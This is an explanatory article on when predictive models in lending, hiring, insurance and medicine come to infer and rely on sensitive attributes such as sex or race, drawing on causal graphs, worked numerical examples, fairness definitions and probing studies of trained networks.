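# When Models Infer Sensitive Attributes to Serve Another Goal

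## What does it mean for a model to use a sensitive attribute as a means?

A sensitive attribute is a trait such as race, sex, age, religion or disability, and many laws restrict how decision-makers may use it. A predictive model can infer such an attribute from other data and rely on the inference, even when its developers have left the attribute out. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict which borrowers will default. The bank deliberately removes sex from the data but keeps records of applicants' card purchases. Women and men buy somewhat different things, and in this bank's records they also default at different rates. The model can therefore improve its predictions by forming an internal estimate of each applicant's sex from their purchases and adjusting the default score to match. The model learns to make this estimate because it improves the predictions, even though nobody asked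 for it.

The bank is imaginary, but people who run lending systems describe something similar, though from impressions rather than measurements. In interviews for *Mindsets and Management* (2025), a study of gender and AI in finance, the US-based head of a fintech company was asked whether its models learn gender and answered, "It definitely gets learned." Another interviewee said that the company does not train its models on gender but that many of the variables correlate with it.

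### Objectives, features and activations

A model is trained on past cases. Each case has features, which are the inputs (income, loan amount, purchases), and a label, which is the outcome to predict (repaid or defaulted). The model turns the features into a score, and training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the scores fit the labels better. The measure of fit is called the objective. The bank's objective is accuracy at predicting default, and sex is not part of it.

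A neural network computes each applicant's score by passing the features through layers of arithmetic. The intermediate values for that applicant are the network's activations. Developers do not assign meanings to them. Training keeps whatever intermediate quantities reduce the error, and one of those might track sex. Many credit models are collections of decision trees, which have no activations in this sense. They can still use the link between shopping and sex, but any inference of sex is spread across thousands of small branching rules.

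### Correlation, causation and causal graphs

Two variables are correlated when knowing one helps to predict the other. Causation is stronger, because it means that changing one variable would change the other. Purchases in the bank's data correlate with default without causing it. If the bank sent every applicant a voucher for a shop that women favour, the vouchers would change the applicants' scores but not whether they repaid their loans.

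A causal graph puts such assumptions on paper. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly affects. A simple graph for the bank would be:

purchases ← sex → type of employment → default

The arrow from sex to employment represents social arrangements, not biology. *Mindsets and Management* lists several, including workplace discrimination, unpaid care work, and the larger share of women in informal and part-time jobs.

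The graph also shows when one variable makes another uninformative. Sex affects default only through employment, so once the bank knows an applicant's employment, learning their sex doesn't help predict default. Purchases and default are linked only through sex, so purchases don't help either once the bank knows the applicant's sex. When two arrows meet at the same variable, knowing that variable can instead make their sources informative about each other. Suppose income and credit history are unrelated in the population, but both affect loan approval. Among approved borrowers, a low income suggests a good credit history, because the bank would otherwise have refused the loan. Lenders constantly face this effect because they observe repayment only on loans they made.

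An inference about sex can arise from an objective that does not mention sex. In an invented example, half of a bank's applicants are women, and 6% of the women and 10% of the men default. The bank has no employment data, but it knows who shops at a certain store, which 80% of the women and 20% of the men do. Women therefore make up 80% of the store's customers, and the customers' default rate is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 10% = 6.8%. For everyone else it is 9.2%. Shopping at the store thus predicts default, even though women who shop there default at the same rate as women who don't.

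Now replace the one store with hundreds of purchases, and let *q* be the probability that an applicant is a woman given everything she or he bought. The best possible prediction is

P(default | purchases) = 0.06*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*) = 0.10 − 0.04*q*

The purchases help predict default only through *q*. A model that predicts as well as possible has in effect computed the probability that the applicant is a woman, because its score is that probability on a different scale. If the bank adds employment to the data, *q* no longer helps, because women and men in the same kind of job default equally often.

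In real data, purchases carry information about income as well as sex. An internal quantity that correlates with sex may therefore be useful because it also correlates with income, and it can be hard to separate the two.

### Absent, encoded, used

Sex might be absent from the bank's model. Leaving it out of the inputs, a policy researchers call unawareness, does not guarantee this, because other features can carry the same information. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, measured how much they carry in a set of 30,000 Taiwanese credit records. They removed gender and trained separate models to predict it from the remaining features. The best result was an AUC of 0.65, which means that, given a random woman and a random man, the model would rank them correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This signal is real but weak, and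 it was stronger when the data still included age and marital status.

Navya and colleagues conclude that a model trained to predict default without using gender discriminates through these proxies, which are features that stand in for gender because they are correlated with it. Their guessing experiment shows that a model built to extract gender can extract some of it, but leaves open whether a model built to predict default does so. They also report that features such as age contributed differently to the predictions for women and for men. That could happen in a model that does not infer gender at all, because the women and men in the data differ in age.

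An attribute is encoded when an analyst can recover it from the model's activations, whether or not it affects the output. Suppose the bank does add employment to the inputs, so that sex no longer helps the model. The network still receives the purchases, and its early layers may pass the purchase pattern along. An analyst could then train a small classifier on the activations and recover sex quite well, even though overwriting that information would not change any score.

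A model uses an attribute when changing the model's internal representation of it changes the output. In the bank without employment data, shifting the model's estimate from "almost certainly a man" to "almost certainly a woman", with everything else fixed, would lower the predicted default risk by nearly four percentage points. This is a causal claim about the model. The predicted risk depends on the estimated sex even though, in the graph above, sex has no direct effect on default.

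The gain from adding sex to a lender's model has to be measured, and it can be small. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a US fintech platform using 79,251 loans from 2019. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained their own model on the same features, without race or sex. They then trained a second model that added both attributes, estimated from names and location. The AUC for predicting default rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. But the first model had overestimated the risk of women and underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, and the second corrected both errors.

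Coots and colleagues did not test whether the first version had inferred sex, but its errors limit how fully it could have done so. A model that had fully recovered sex from the other features, and made the best use of it, would not have been wrong about women on average. In this case, a fuller inference would have helped women, because the first version overestimated their risk.

Whether an estimate of sex counts against men or women depends on the records a model learns from. In the audited US loans, men defaulted more often than women. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) uses 1,000 German loans in which women defaulted more often, at 35.16% compared with 27.68% for men. An estimate of sex learned from those loans alone would tend to count against women. No single variable in the German data is strongly tied to both gender and default, but several scoring models trained on the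 data were still unfair. Many weak links may have added up to a strong one, or the unfairness may have arisen in some other way.

### "Instrumental" means "as a means"

An attribute is an instrumental intermediate when a model infers and uses it because the inference serves an objective that does not include it. The attribute is instrumental in the everyday sense that it is a means to that objective. If sex stopped helping to predict default, training would no longer reward the bank's model for estimating it. By contrast, when a manager wants fewer female customers and picks shopping data as a cover, excluding women is the end and the shopping data are the means.

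"Means" describes the attribute's role in a computation. It does not imply that the model has intentions, or that the use is harmless or lawful. If an applicant pays a higher rate because a network estimated her sex, the rate is the same whether that estimate was the goal or a step toward another goal.

It is also unrelated to instrumental variables, which statisticians use to estimate causal effects. An instrumental variable shifts a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. The classic example is a draft lottery. It changes who serves in the army, and economists have used it to estimate the effect of military service on later earnings.

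Some legal scholars regard instrumental use as close to inevitable. Swisher (2026), in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, argues that an algorithm optimised for prediction will find and exploit features correlated with race, because in a racially unequal society race and its proxies predict the outcomes that matter to lenders, employers and courts. That is a good reason to look for such use, but it isn't inevitable, because whether an attribute helps depends on what other information the model has. In the bank's graph, for example, sex no longer helped with prediction once employment was recorded.

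### A disparity that needs no inference

Groups can also fare differently when a model has inferred nothing about them. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores and the medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra-care programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. The algorithm's inputs were insurance claims data, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race.

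At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier White patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

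The cause was the label the algorithm was trained to predict. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but they trained it to predict the following year's medical spending. It predicted spending well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the health system spends about $1,800 less per year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understates Black patients' need.

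An algorithm can produce this gap without inferring race. An untrained rule that ranked patients only by last year's bill would produce the same kind of gap. Obermeyer and colleagues did not test whether the algorithm also inferred race, so the case does not rule this out. Their evidence that the label was the main cause comes from experiments in which they trained new models in the same way, always without race as an input, and changed only what the models predicted. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and a label that combined health with cost reduced it by 84%.

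Within a day of publication, New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the parent company of Optum, which developed the algorithm. They asked it to show that the tool was unbiased or stop using it, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quoted UnitedHealth's statement on the study's release, which welcomed the researchers' validation that the model was "highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, but the racial bias arose because it predicted cost.

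In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that Swisher describes as a response to this kind of failure. The rule, listed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids discrimination through such tools and requires providers to look for tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or disability. Searching the hospital algorithm's inputs for race would have found nothing. In October 2025 a court struck down parts of the wider regulation, but only as they concerned gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed in June that the other provisions remained in force. In July HHS (2026) ended liability under a separate set of civil rights regulations for disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group disproportionately.

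A better label repaired most of the damage in the hospital case because spending did not quite match the programme's purpose. The bank cannot fix its model this way because it does want to predict repayment, and doing so well may involve estimating the applicant's sex. When does training a model for one purpose lead it to infer a sensitive attribute? And when it does, can anyone distinguish the use of that attribute as a means from the uses that ethics or law prohibits, both in definition and inside a working model?

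## When does an unrelated objective reward inferring a sensitive attribute?

Estimating applicants' sex helped the bank's model only while the bank had no record of their jobs. A short formula explains why, and it holds for any predictor and any attribute.

### The best prediction averages over a guess

Let *Y* be the outcome, *x* the features a model receives about a person, and *A* a sensitive attribute that it does not receive. Under the usual training objectives, such as mean squared error, the best possible prediction is the average outcome among everyone with the same features, written E[*Y* | *x*]. Now sort those people by attribute. A share P(*a* | *x*) of them have the value *a*, and their average outcome is E[*Y* | *x*, *a*]. The overall average weights each group's average by the group's share:

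E[*Y* | *x*] = Σ E[*Y* | *x*, *a*] · P(*a* | *x*)

The sum runs over the possible values of *a*. The first factor is the prediction the model would make if it were given the attribute. The second is the best guess about the attribute that the features allow. The bank's prediction, 0.06*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*), was a sum of this kind over two groups.

The guess doesn't affect the best prediction if the attribute doesn't help predict *Y* once the features are known. In that case E[*Y* | *x*, *a*] has the same value, *m*(*x*), for every *a*. The shares add up to 1, so the sum, which is the best prediction, is also *m*(*x*). This is true even if the features reveal the attribute perfectly.

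Guessing the attribute also doesn't improve the prediction if the features carry no information about it, because P(*a* | *x*) is then the same for everyone. An objective therefore rewards the inference only when knowing the attribute would improve the prediction and the features contain some evidence of it.

Actuaries have studied the formula closely because many laws forbid insurers to price by sex or ethnicity. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, derive it for a price that ignores the protected characteristic, and conclude that the price implicitly infers the characteristic. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, use the same formula to build prices that replace that inference with fixed shares for everybody. They note that the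 replacement changes nothing when, given the other features, claims do not depend on the characteristic. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) works through such an example, where the features correlate with the characteristic but the best price is the same with or without it.

In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) imagine a hiring model that learns to imitate human reviewers' scores from a single feature, the applicant's degree. The reviewers value maths and statistics equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and take one off for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians. The best prediction for a mathematician is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, and for a statistician it is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. The model marks applicants down for studying statistics, though no reviewer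 did, because the degree is evidence of sex.

"Implicit" is a weak term here, because the formula is an identity and holds for any variable in place of *A*, including shoe size. A model can also output the right average without computing either factor separately. The formula therefore shows what an optimal prediction must equal and when a better guess of *A* would improve it, but not whether a particular model makes that guess.

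### Responding to an attribute without inferring it

Before training a predictor, researchers can use a causal graph to ask which variables an optimal one would rely on. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines two properties for this purpose. It uses "incentive" to mean only that the objective favours a behaviour, in that every optimal predictor shows it.

A variable has *value of information* if the best achievable performance is higher with the variable than without it. You can check this on a graph by drawing an arrow from the variable to the prediction, then asking whether the variable could still be informative about the outcome, given everything else the predictor receives. If not, its value of information is zero.

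An objective can reward inferring a sensitive attribute even if the attribute has no causal effect on the outcome. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski argues that prediction does not require a causal mechanism, and that omitting race harms patients when the omission changes which treatment looks best. He is replying to medical researchers who have argued that doctors should use race in risk estimates only if they can name such a mechanism.

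A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal predictor would, in at least some circumstances, change its output in response to a change in the variable. To check for one, we first delete the arrows into the prediction from features that don't help, then look for a chain of arrows leading from the variable to the prediction. Every arrow in the chain must point toward the prediction, because a change to a variable affects only what is downstream of it.

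The two properties come apart in an example about university admissions. A university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In this invented cohort, gender affects nothing, and race affects grades only through the school:

race → high school → quality of education → university grade

Race has a response incentive because if an applicant's race had been different, the applicant might have attended a different school, which would have changed the prediction. But race has no value of information, because knowing it doesn't help predict the grade once the university knows the school. The most accurate model possible therefore responds to race, but inferring race would not make it more accurate.

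If the university withholds the high school from the model, the response incentive on race disappears, because none of the model's remaining inputs depends on race. But race now has value of information, because it is evidence about the school. A model whose only input is gender cannot exploit this. If the university later adds applicants' postcodes, which may correlate with race, the model has both a use for race and a way to estimate it. Everitt and colleagues warn that such unanticipated correlations can give a model access to an attribute that nobody supplied.

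The same tests apply to the bank:

| Predictor and attribute | Features the model receives | Value of information | Response incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, race | High school, gender | No | Yes |
| University, race | Gender | Yes | No |
| University, gender | High school, gender | No | No |
| Bank, sex | Purchases | Yes | Yes |
| Bank, sex | Purchases, employment | No | Yes |

Of these models, only the bank's model without employment data gains from inferring a sensitive attribute. After the bank adds employment data, sex still affects the model's score because it affects the jobs people hold.

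Inference does not strictly require a response incentive either. A surname is evidence of ethnicity because both come from a person's parents, and a model can use that link even though changing only the person's ethnicity would not change their surname. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, list the general question of when a system has an incentive to use one observation as a proxy for another variable as unsolved. They think the two properties offer clues but do not settle it.

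### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction as counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different. The comparison carries the change through to everything the attribute affects and holds the person's other circumstances fixed. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal predictors violate this condition exactly when the attribute has a response incentive.

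For the university, accuracy and counterfactual fairness therefore conflict as long as the model takes the applicant's high school as an input. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing this input, which lowers accuracy and, as described above, gives race a value of information it did not have before.

Some philosophers of fairness think counterfactual fairness classifies too many fair predictions as unfair. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) describes a transport department that measures people's driving ability, predicts their accident rates from it, and issues licences accordingly. A severe visual impairment lowers driving ability, so the prediction for someone with one would have been different without it. The prediction therefore violates counterfactual fairness, even though most people would think it fair to judge drivers by how well they drive.

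The department's model does not need to infer who has an impairment, because its inputs include driving ability. Another department without a driving test might estimate impairments from people's shopping. Counterfactual fairness rules out both models, so it cannot be used to tell whether a model has inferred the attribute.

Under this definition, giving a model the sensitive attribute can also make it fairer. In an example from *Counterfactual Fairness*, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents, so an insurer that prices by car colour overcharges them.

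If the insurer adds race to a linear regression, the problem disappears. Race and aggression both affect which colour a driver chooses, so knowing race helps the insurer interpret the colour. A red car is weaker evidence of aggression when its owner belongs to a group that likes red anyway. Race therefore has value of information even though it is unrelated to accidents.

### A biased test and an unbiased outcome

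Ashurst and colleagues analyse a case with the same structure in enough detail to calculate every prediction. A model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course, using only the result of an initial test. Half the students are women, and half of each sex have high musical aptitude. In both sexes, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of low-aptitude students pass the final test. The initial test is biased against high-aptitude women, 90% of whom pass it, compared with all high-aptitude men. Low-aptitude students of either sex pass it 5% of the time.

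Without information about sex, the model can give only two scores, one for students who pass the initial test and one for those who fail. Across both sexes, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of low-aptitude students pass the initial test, so 95% of those who pass have high aptitude. Their chance of passing the final test is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. For those who fail the initial test, it is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. More men than women pass the initial test (52.5% against 47.5%), so the average score is 0.520 for men and 0.480 for women. Half of each group actually passes the final test, so the gap of 0.04 comes entirely from the model.

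Now the developers add sex as an input. A man who failed the initial test must have low aptitude, since no high-aptitude man fails it, so his score should be 0.05. (The paper's table lists 0.01, but the stated rates give 0.05.) The test misses some high-aptitude women, who make up about 9.5% of the women who failed. The score for a woman who failed should therefore be 0.136.

| Students | Score without sex | Score with sex |
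|---|---|---|
| Women who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Men who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Women who failed the initial test | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Men who failed the initial test | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| All women, on average | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| All men, on average | 0.520 | 0.500 |

The gap closes, but women who passed the initial test now score slightly lower, because passing is slightly weaker evidence of aptitude in a woman. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that talented women may find this change unfair. The new model is also not counterfactually fair, since a man who failed would have scored higher had he been a woman. The adjustment for gender cancels out only on average here, unlike the adjustment for race in the red-car regression, which cancels out for each person.

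The paper goes no further than supplying the attribute, but its rates allow another calculation. Suppose the developers withhold sex and add a feature that matches it 90% of the time and has no other connection with aptitude or the tests. A first name might be such a feature. Among students who failed the initial test and have a typically female name, 90.9% are women, and the averaging formula gives

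0.909 × 0.136 + 0.091 × 0.050 = 0.128

Among those with a typically male name who failed, 10.9% are women, and the best score is 0.059. The gap between women's and men's average scores falls from 0.04 to about 0.015.

The name is useful here only as evidence of sex, and sex is useful only as an intermediate step in interpreting the initial test. Inferring sex makes the predictions less unfair to women as a group. The remaining errors affect people whose names mislead the model. A woman with a typically male name who failed the initial test scores 0.059, worse than the 0.095 she would get from a model that ignored names.

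### Gaps that the model adds

To measure how much of a disparity comes from the model, Ashurst and colleagues compare the gap in the predictions with the gap in the labels. They define *introduced total variation* as

|average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0| − |average label for group 1 − average label for group 0|

The value is positive if the model widened the gap and negative if it narrowed it. In the music test without sex, the value is 0.04 − 0 = 0.04.

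Their results tie this measure to value of information. Some losses, including mean squared error and cross-entropy, the two most common in practice, are minimised by predicting the expected outcome. Under these losses, the objective can favour an introduced gap only if the model lacks the attribute, the attribute could have value of information, and the model relies on some feature correlated with the attribute. In the music example, the model cannot separate the effects of aptitude and sex on a failed test, so it attributes part of the test's bias to aptitude.

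Supplying the attribute removes the incentive because the predictions then have the same gap between groups as the labels. A model that has *A* predicts E[*Y* | *x*, *a*] for each person, and averaging those predictions over a group gives E[*Y* | *a*], the group's actual average.

Whether that is desirable depends on the labels. The music labels had no gap between men and women, so supplying sex produced equal average scores. The other reviewers favoured men by two points, and a model that receives the applicants' sex will reproduce that bias in full, predicting 6 for every man and 4 for every woman. When the model did not receive sex, and there were equal numbers of men and women, its average scores were 5.36 for men and 4.64 for women.

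The introduced total variation in the reviewers' case is therefore 0.72 − 2 = −1.28. This looks like an improvement, but the figure does not show the penalty on statisticians, which no reviewer imposed. Ashurst and colleagues propose detecting that penalty with a second measure, which tracks effects along separate causal paths.

The result changes if the objective counts only whether a yes-or-no prediction is right. Suppose 80% of male applicants have maths degrees and 80% of female applicants have statistics degrees. On a hiring test, 51% of the mathematicians and 49% of the statisticians pass. The pass rates are then 50.6% for men and 49.4% for women, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. A model trained with squared error predicts a 51% chance of passing for mathematicians and 49% for statisticians, which reproduces that gap.

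Under an all-or-nothing loss, the best model predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It predicts a pass for 80% of the men and 20% of the women, so the gap is now 0.6, or 50 times as large. Sex still has no value of information here, because it affects the result only through the degree, which the model already has, so the objective doesn't reward inferring it.

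Many systems that produce a probability end in a yes-or-no decision, and a cut-off at 0.5 has the same effect as an all-or-nothing loss. In the music example, this cut-off accepts everyone who passed the initial test, which is 52.5% of the men and 47.5% of the women. Giving the model each person's sex no longer helps, because it moves nobody's score across the cut-off. Ashurst and colleagues point out that accepting people at random, with probabilities equal to their scores, would preserve the equal averages, though few institutions would defend admission by lottery.

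### Simplifying a model can make group membership useful

So far, the missing information has been part of the set-up, but developers also create gaps when they simplify a model. They may do this to make the model easier to understand or to reduce the cost of collecting data. Standard protections against overfitting, such as limits on the size of a decision tree, also simplify models.

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) models an institution that admits applicants in order of merit. Merit depends only on an applicant's features, so two applicants with identical features are equally good whatever their group. One group is disadvantaged, in the sense that the better a combination of features is, the rarer it is in that group relative to the other. A simplified model lumps together applicants with different features and assigns them all the average merit of the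 lump.

Their example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Putting invented numbers into their two-trait model shows the effect. Suppose an applicant is worth admitting only if they have both strong grades and a strong essay. In the advantaged group, 90% have strong grades and 80% have strong essays. In the disadvantaged group, which is the same size, 10% have strong grades and 20% have strong essays. Within each group, having strong grades is independent of having a strong essay.

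A college that looks at both grades and essays has no use for an applicant's group. If it ignores the essays, group membership helps it distinguish among applicants with strong grades. Overall, 74% of these applicants are worth admitting, but the share is 80% among the advantaged and only 20% among the disadvantaged. A college that cares only about merit will therefore rank the advantaged applicants first, even ahead of disadvantaged applicants whose unread essays are excellent.

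Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this always happens in their model. If any simplification ignores group membership and lumps together applicants of different merit, splitting the lumps by group raises the average merit of those admitted for at least one number of available places and never lowers it. The split also reduces the disadvantaged group's share of places for at least one such number and never increases it. Discarding a feature has therefore given group membership a value of information that it lacked before.

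The college in their model can look up each applicant's group. If it could not, but still had other data that hinted at the group, the averaging formula would apply and training would reward inferring the group.

Supplying the attribute helped the disadvantaged group in the music test but hurts it in the college example. In both cases, it makes each group's average prediction match its average outcome, so it helps the disadvantaged group when the other features understate that group's performance and hurts it when they overstate it. In the college example, 72% of the advantaged group and 2% of the disadvantaged group are worth admitting, a gap of 0.70. The grades-only model's average scores for the two groups differ by only 0.59, so adding group membership widens the gap. In the music test, the model without the attribute predicted a gap where none existed, and adding the attribute removed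 it.

A model can also use group membership to help a disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple model there is a more complex one that does at least as well on both merit and equity at every admission rate, and better on both at some rate. In the example, the college could read the essays of disadvantaged applicants with strong grades and admit the best of them first. But optimizing only for accuracy need not produce that model, because equity doesn't count toward the objective.

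Human decision-makers appear to respond to missing information in a similar way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban-the-box" policies, which forbid employers to ask job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks increased after the policies took effect. Employers who could no longer see criminal records may have relied more on race to guess who had one. This interpretation is plausible but not established, because the experiment measured callbacks rather than employers' reasoning.

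### The size of the reward

Information can have a positive but tiny value. In the music example, adding students' sex as an input lowers the best predictor's mean squared error from 0.0860 to 0.0851, about 1%. Adding instead a name that indicates sex with 90% accuracy lowers it to 0.0854. Training would therefore reward a model only slightly for working out students' sex.

*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) estimated diabetes risk from age and body mass index in a US health survey of about 18,000 people. About 2% of Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes, compared with just under 1.5% of White patients with a predicted risk of 2%. Adding race to the model largely corrected these errors, but adding about ten other features, including income, insurance status and family history, did not. The model did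 not recover enough information about race from those features to make up for leaving race out.

Even so, including race in the model changed few decisions. Guidelines suggest screening people whose risk exceeds about 1.5%. With or without race, the recommendation was the same for 84% of Asian patients and 97% of Black patients. The patients whose recommendation changed were close to the cut-off, where screening does about as much good as harm. If a screening costs $100, adding race to the model was worth about $1.50 per person.

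In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, the same group (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) later examined established risk models for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, all of which include race. To remove race, they applied the averaging formula directly. They calculated each patient's risk once for each racial group, then weighted the results by each group's share of the people whose other risk factors matched the patient's.

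At least 95% of patients received the same recommendation whether or not race was included. For heart disease, including race added a net benefit of 2.0 per 10,000 people to a baseline of 388, where one unit is the benefit of treating one person who has the disease or would develop it. These figures assume that the original models are correct and don't measure how actual patients fared.

Including race matters more when treatment is scarce. If statins were limited to people with a heart-disease risk above 12% (roughly the riskiest quarter), including race would raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from a baseline of about 533. The cut-off would then be well above the point where treatment becomes worthwhile, so a changed decision would affect the patient more.

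Training a model to minimize prediction error rewards every gain in accuracy, including gains that change no decision. The model could therefore learn to infer race from other features even where the inference barely helps the clinic using the model. An objective that scored only the final decisions would remove most of that reward.

### From optimal predictors to trained ones

The graph results all describe optimal predictors and assume that the causal graph is correct, but a correct graph can be hard to draw. *Causal Humility* (2026) applied three standard causal discovery algorithms to the Adult data set, a set of US income records that fairness researchers often use. The algorithms did not agree on any complete causal path from race, sex, age or marital status to income. An analyst who wanted to know whether sex has a response incentive in a model of these incomes would have to use judgement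 to choose the graph.

A correct graph can show that the value of information must be zero, but when the graph allows a positive value, the actual value may still be negligible. Ashurst and colleagues generated random six-variable models to see how often a gap that the graph allowed was actually introduced. In 1,000 models whose graphs allowed such a gap under an all-or-nothing loss, it exceeded 0.01 in 20% of them. Under losses that favour the expected outcome, it did so in 16% of another 1,000. They read this as evidence that the effect is common, but in about four out of five models the gap was 0.01 or less. Random models may not resemble lending or hiring, so these results don't transfer directly to practice.

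Training may not find the optimal predictor. A network might fail to learn an inference that would lower its error by 1%, especially if the data is scarce or noisy. It might also rely on an attribute that an optimal predictor would ignore. For example, the bank's records could include employment in a form that is hard to use, such as free text, and a network that had not learned to interpret it could use sex instead.

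Two models can also give identical scores but compute them differently. The music model with names has only four possible inputs, so it could store a score for each without estimating anyone's sex. A model that combines hundreds of purchases cannot store a score for every combination, and a single internal estimate of sex would be a compact way to summarise them. That is a reason to expect such estimates in large networks, but finding out whether they exist requires examining the networks' activations.

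## Do trained networks encode attributes that nobody asked for?

Researchers usually look for an attribute in a network's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from them. To check whether the bank's network encodes sex, an analyst would take data on several thousand applicants whose sex she knows from other records, run it through the trained network and save the activations at one layer. She would then train the probe to predict sex from those activations, leaving the network unchanged, and test the probe on applicants who were not used to train it.

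A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. If 80% of the applicants are men, a probe that always answers "man" is right 80% of the time, so a useful probe has to beat that figure. An untrained copy of the network, with random internal numbers, is a stricter baseline, because even random calculations preserve much of the information in the input. A classifier trained directly on the inputs shows how well sex can be predicted from them. No layer can contain more information about sex than the inputs do, but training can make that information easier to extract.

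The result also depends on the kind of probe. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it succeeds only when the attribute is easy to read from them. A probe with its own layers can find more, but it may be doing computation that the network never did. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the attribute is absent, since a stronger probe might have found it.

### Overlearning

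Song and Shmatikov (2019) ran an early, wide-ranging test in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained seven neural networks on simple tasks and probed the last hidden layer of each for an attribute that was not part of the task.

| What the network learned to predict | What the probe looked for | Largest class | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality risk, from medical records without age | Age range | 16.0% | 32.5% |
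| Gender, from faces | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender, from faces of 500 known people | Identity | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoors or outdoors, from photographs | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Age, from tweets | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Review score, from the text of the review | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Identity, from heads cropped out of photographs | Whether two heads come from the same photograph | 68.5% | 88.0% |

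Every probe was at least 16 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the largest class. Song and Shmatikov called this "overlearning" and argued that the attributes were statistically unrelated to the tasks. They reported Cramér's V values between 0.033 and 0.149, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

Some of those values look too low. A person's identity determines their gender in the data, so V should be 1 for that pair, but the paper lists 0.044. Dividing by the larger number of categories in the formula gives that figure, but the standard definition uses the smaller number. After correction, gender and race are still almost unrelated in the face data, with a V below 0.1, while V for age and mortality risk is about 0.42. The network trained on medical records may therefore encode age because age helps with its task. If the network also uses age, then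 age would be an instrumental intermediate.

Race in the gender classifier is a better example of a by-product. Even with a weak correlation, race could still help a network interpret other features, such as a jawline, as in the red-car example. Another of Song and Shmatikov's experiments rules this out. They trained gender classifiers on faces of one race only, so estimating race could not have improved any training prediction. They then probed these classifiers with faces of four races. The probes identified race with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, almost as well as when the classifiers were trained on faces of several races.

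To find out where such features come from, Song and Shmatikov compared networks trained to predict gender with networks trained to predict the sensitive attribute. The lower layers of the two learned very similar features, and did so early in training. Song and Shmatikov suspect that training on varied data leads a network to learn general features. A gender classifier trained on images of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of images of 50 people.

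They also measured how much the learned features help a network learn a sensitive attribute. They retrained each network to predict the attribute on a small new data set and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same data. The network trained on tweets gained 7 to 13 points over the one trained from scratch in identifying authors. The gender classifier gained only 0.3 to 4.7 points in predicting race, and the medical network showed no consistent gain in predicting age. Much of the information that the probes found may therefore have been easy to get from the inputs anyway.

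### Attempts to censor the attribute

Song and Shmatikov then tried two methods to stop the networks from encoding the attributes. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to infer the attribute from the first network's activations, while the first is trained to do its task and make the second fail. The other method penalizes the information that the activations carry about the attribute and about the input in general.

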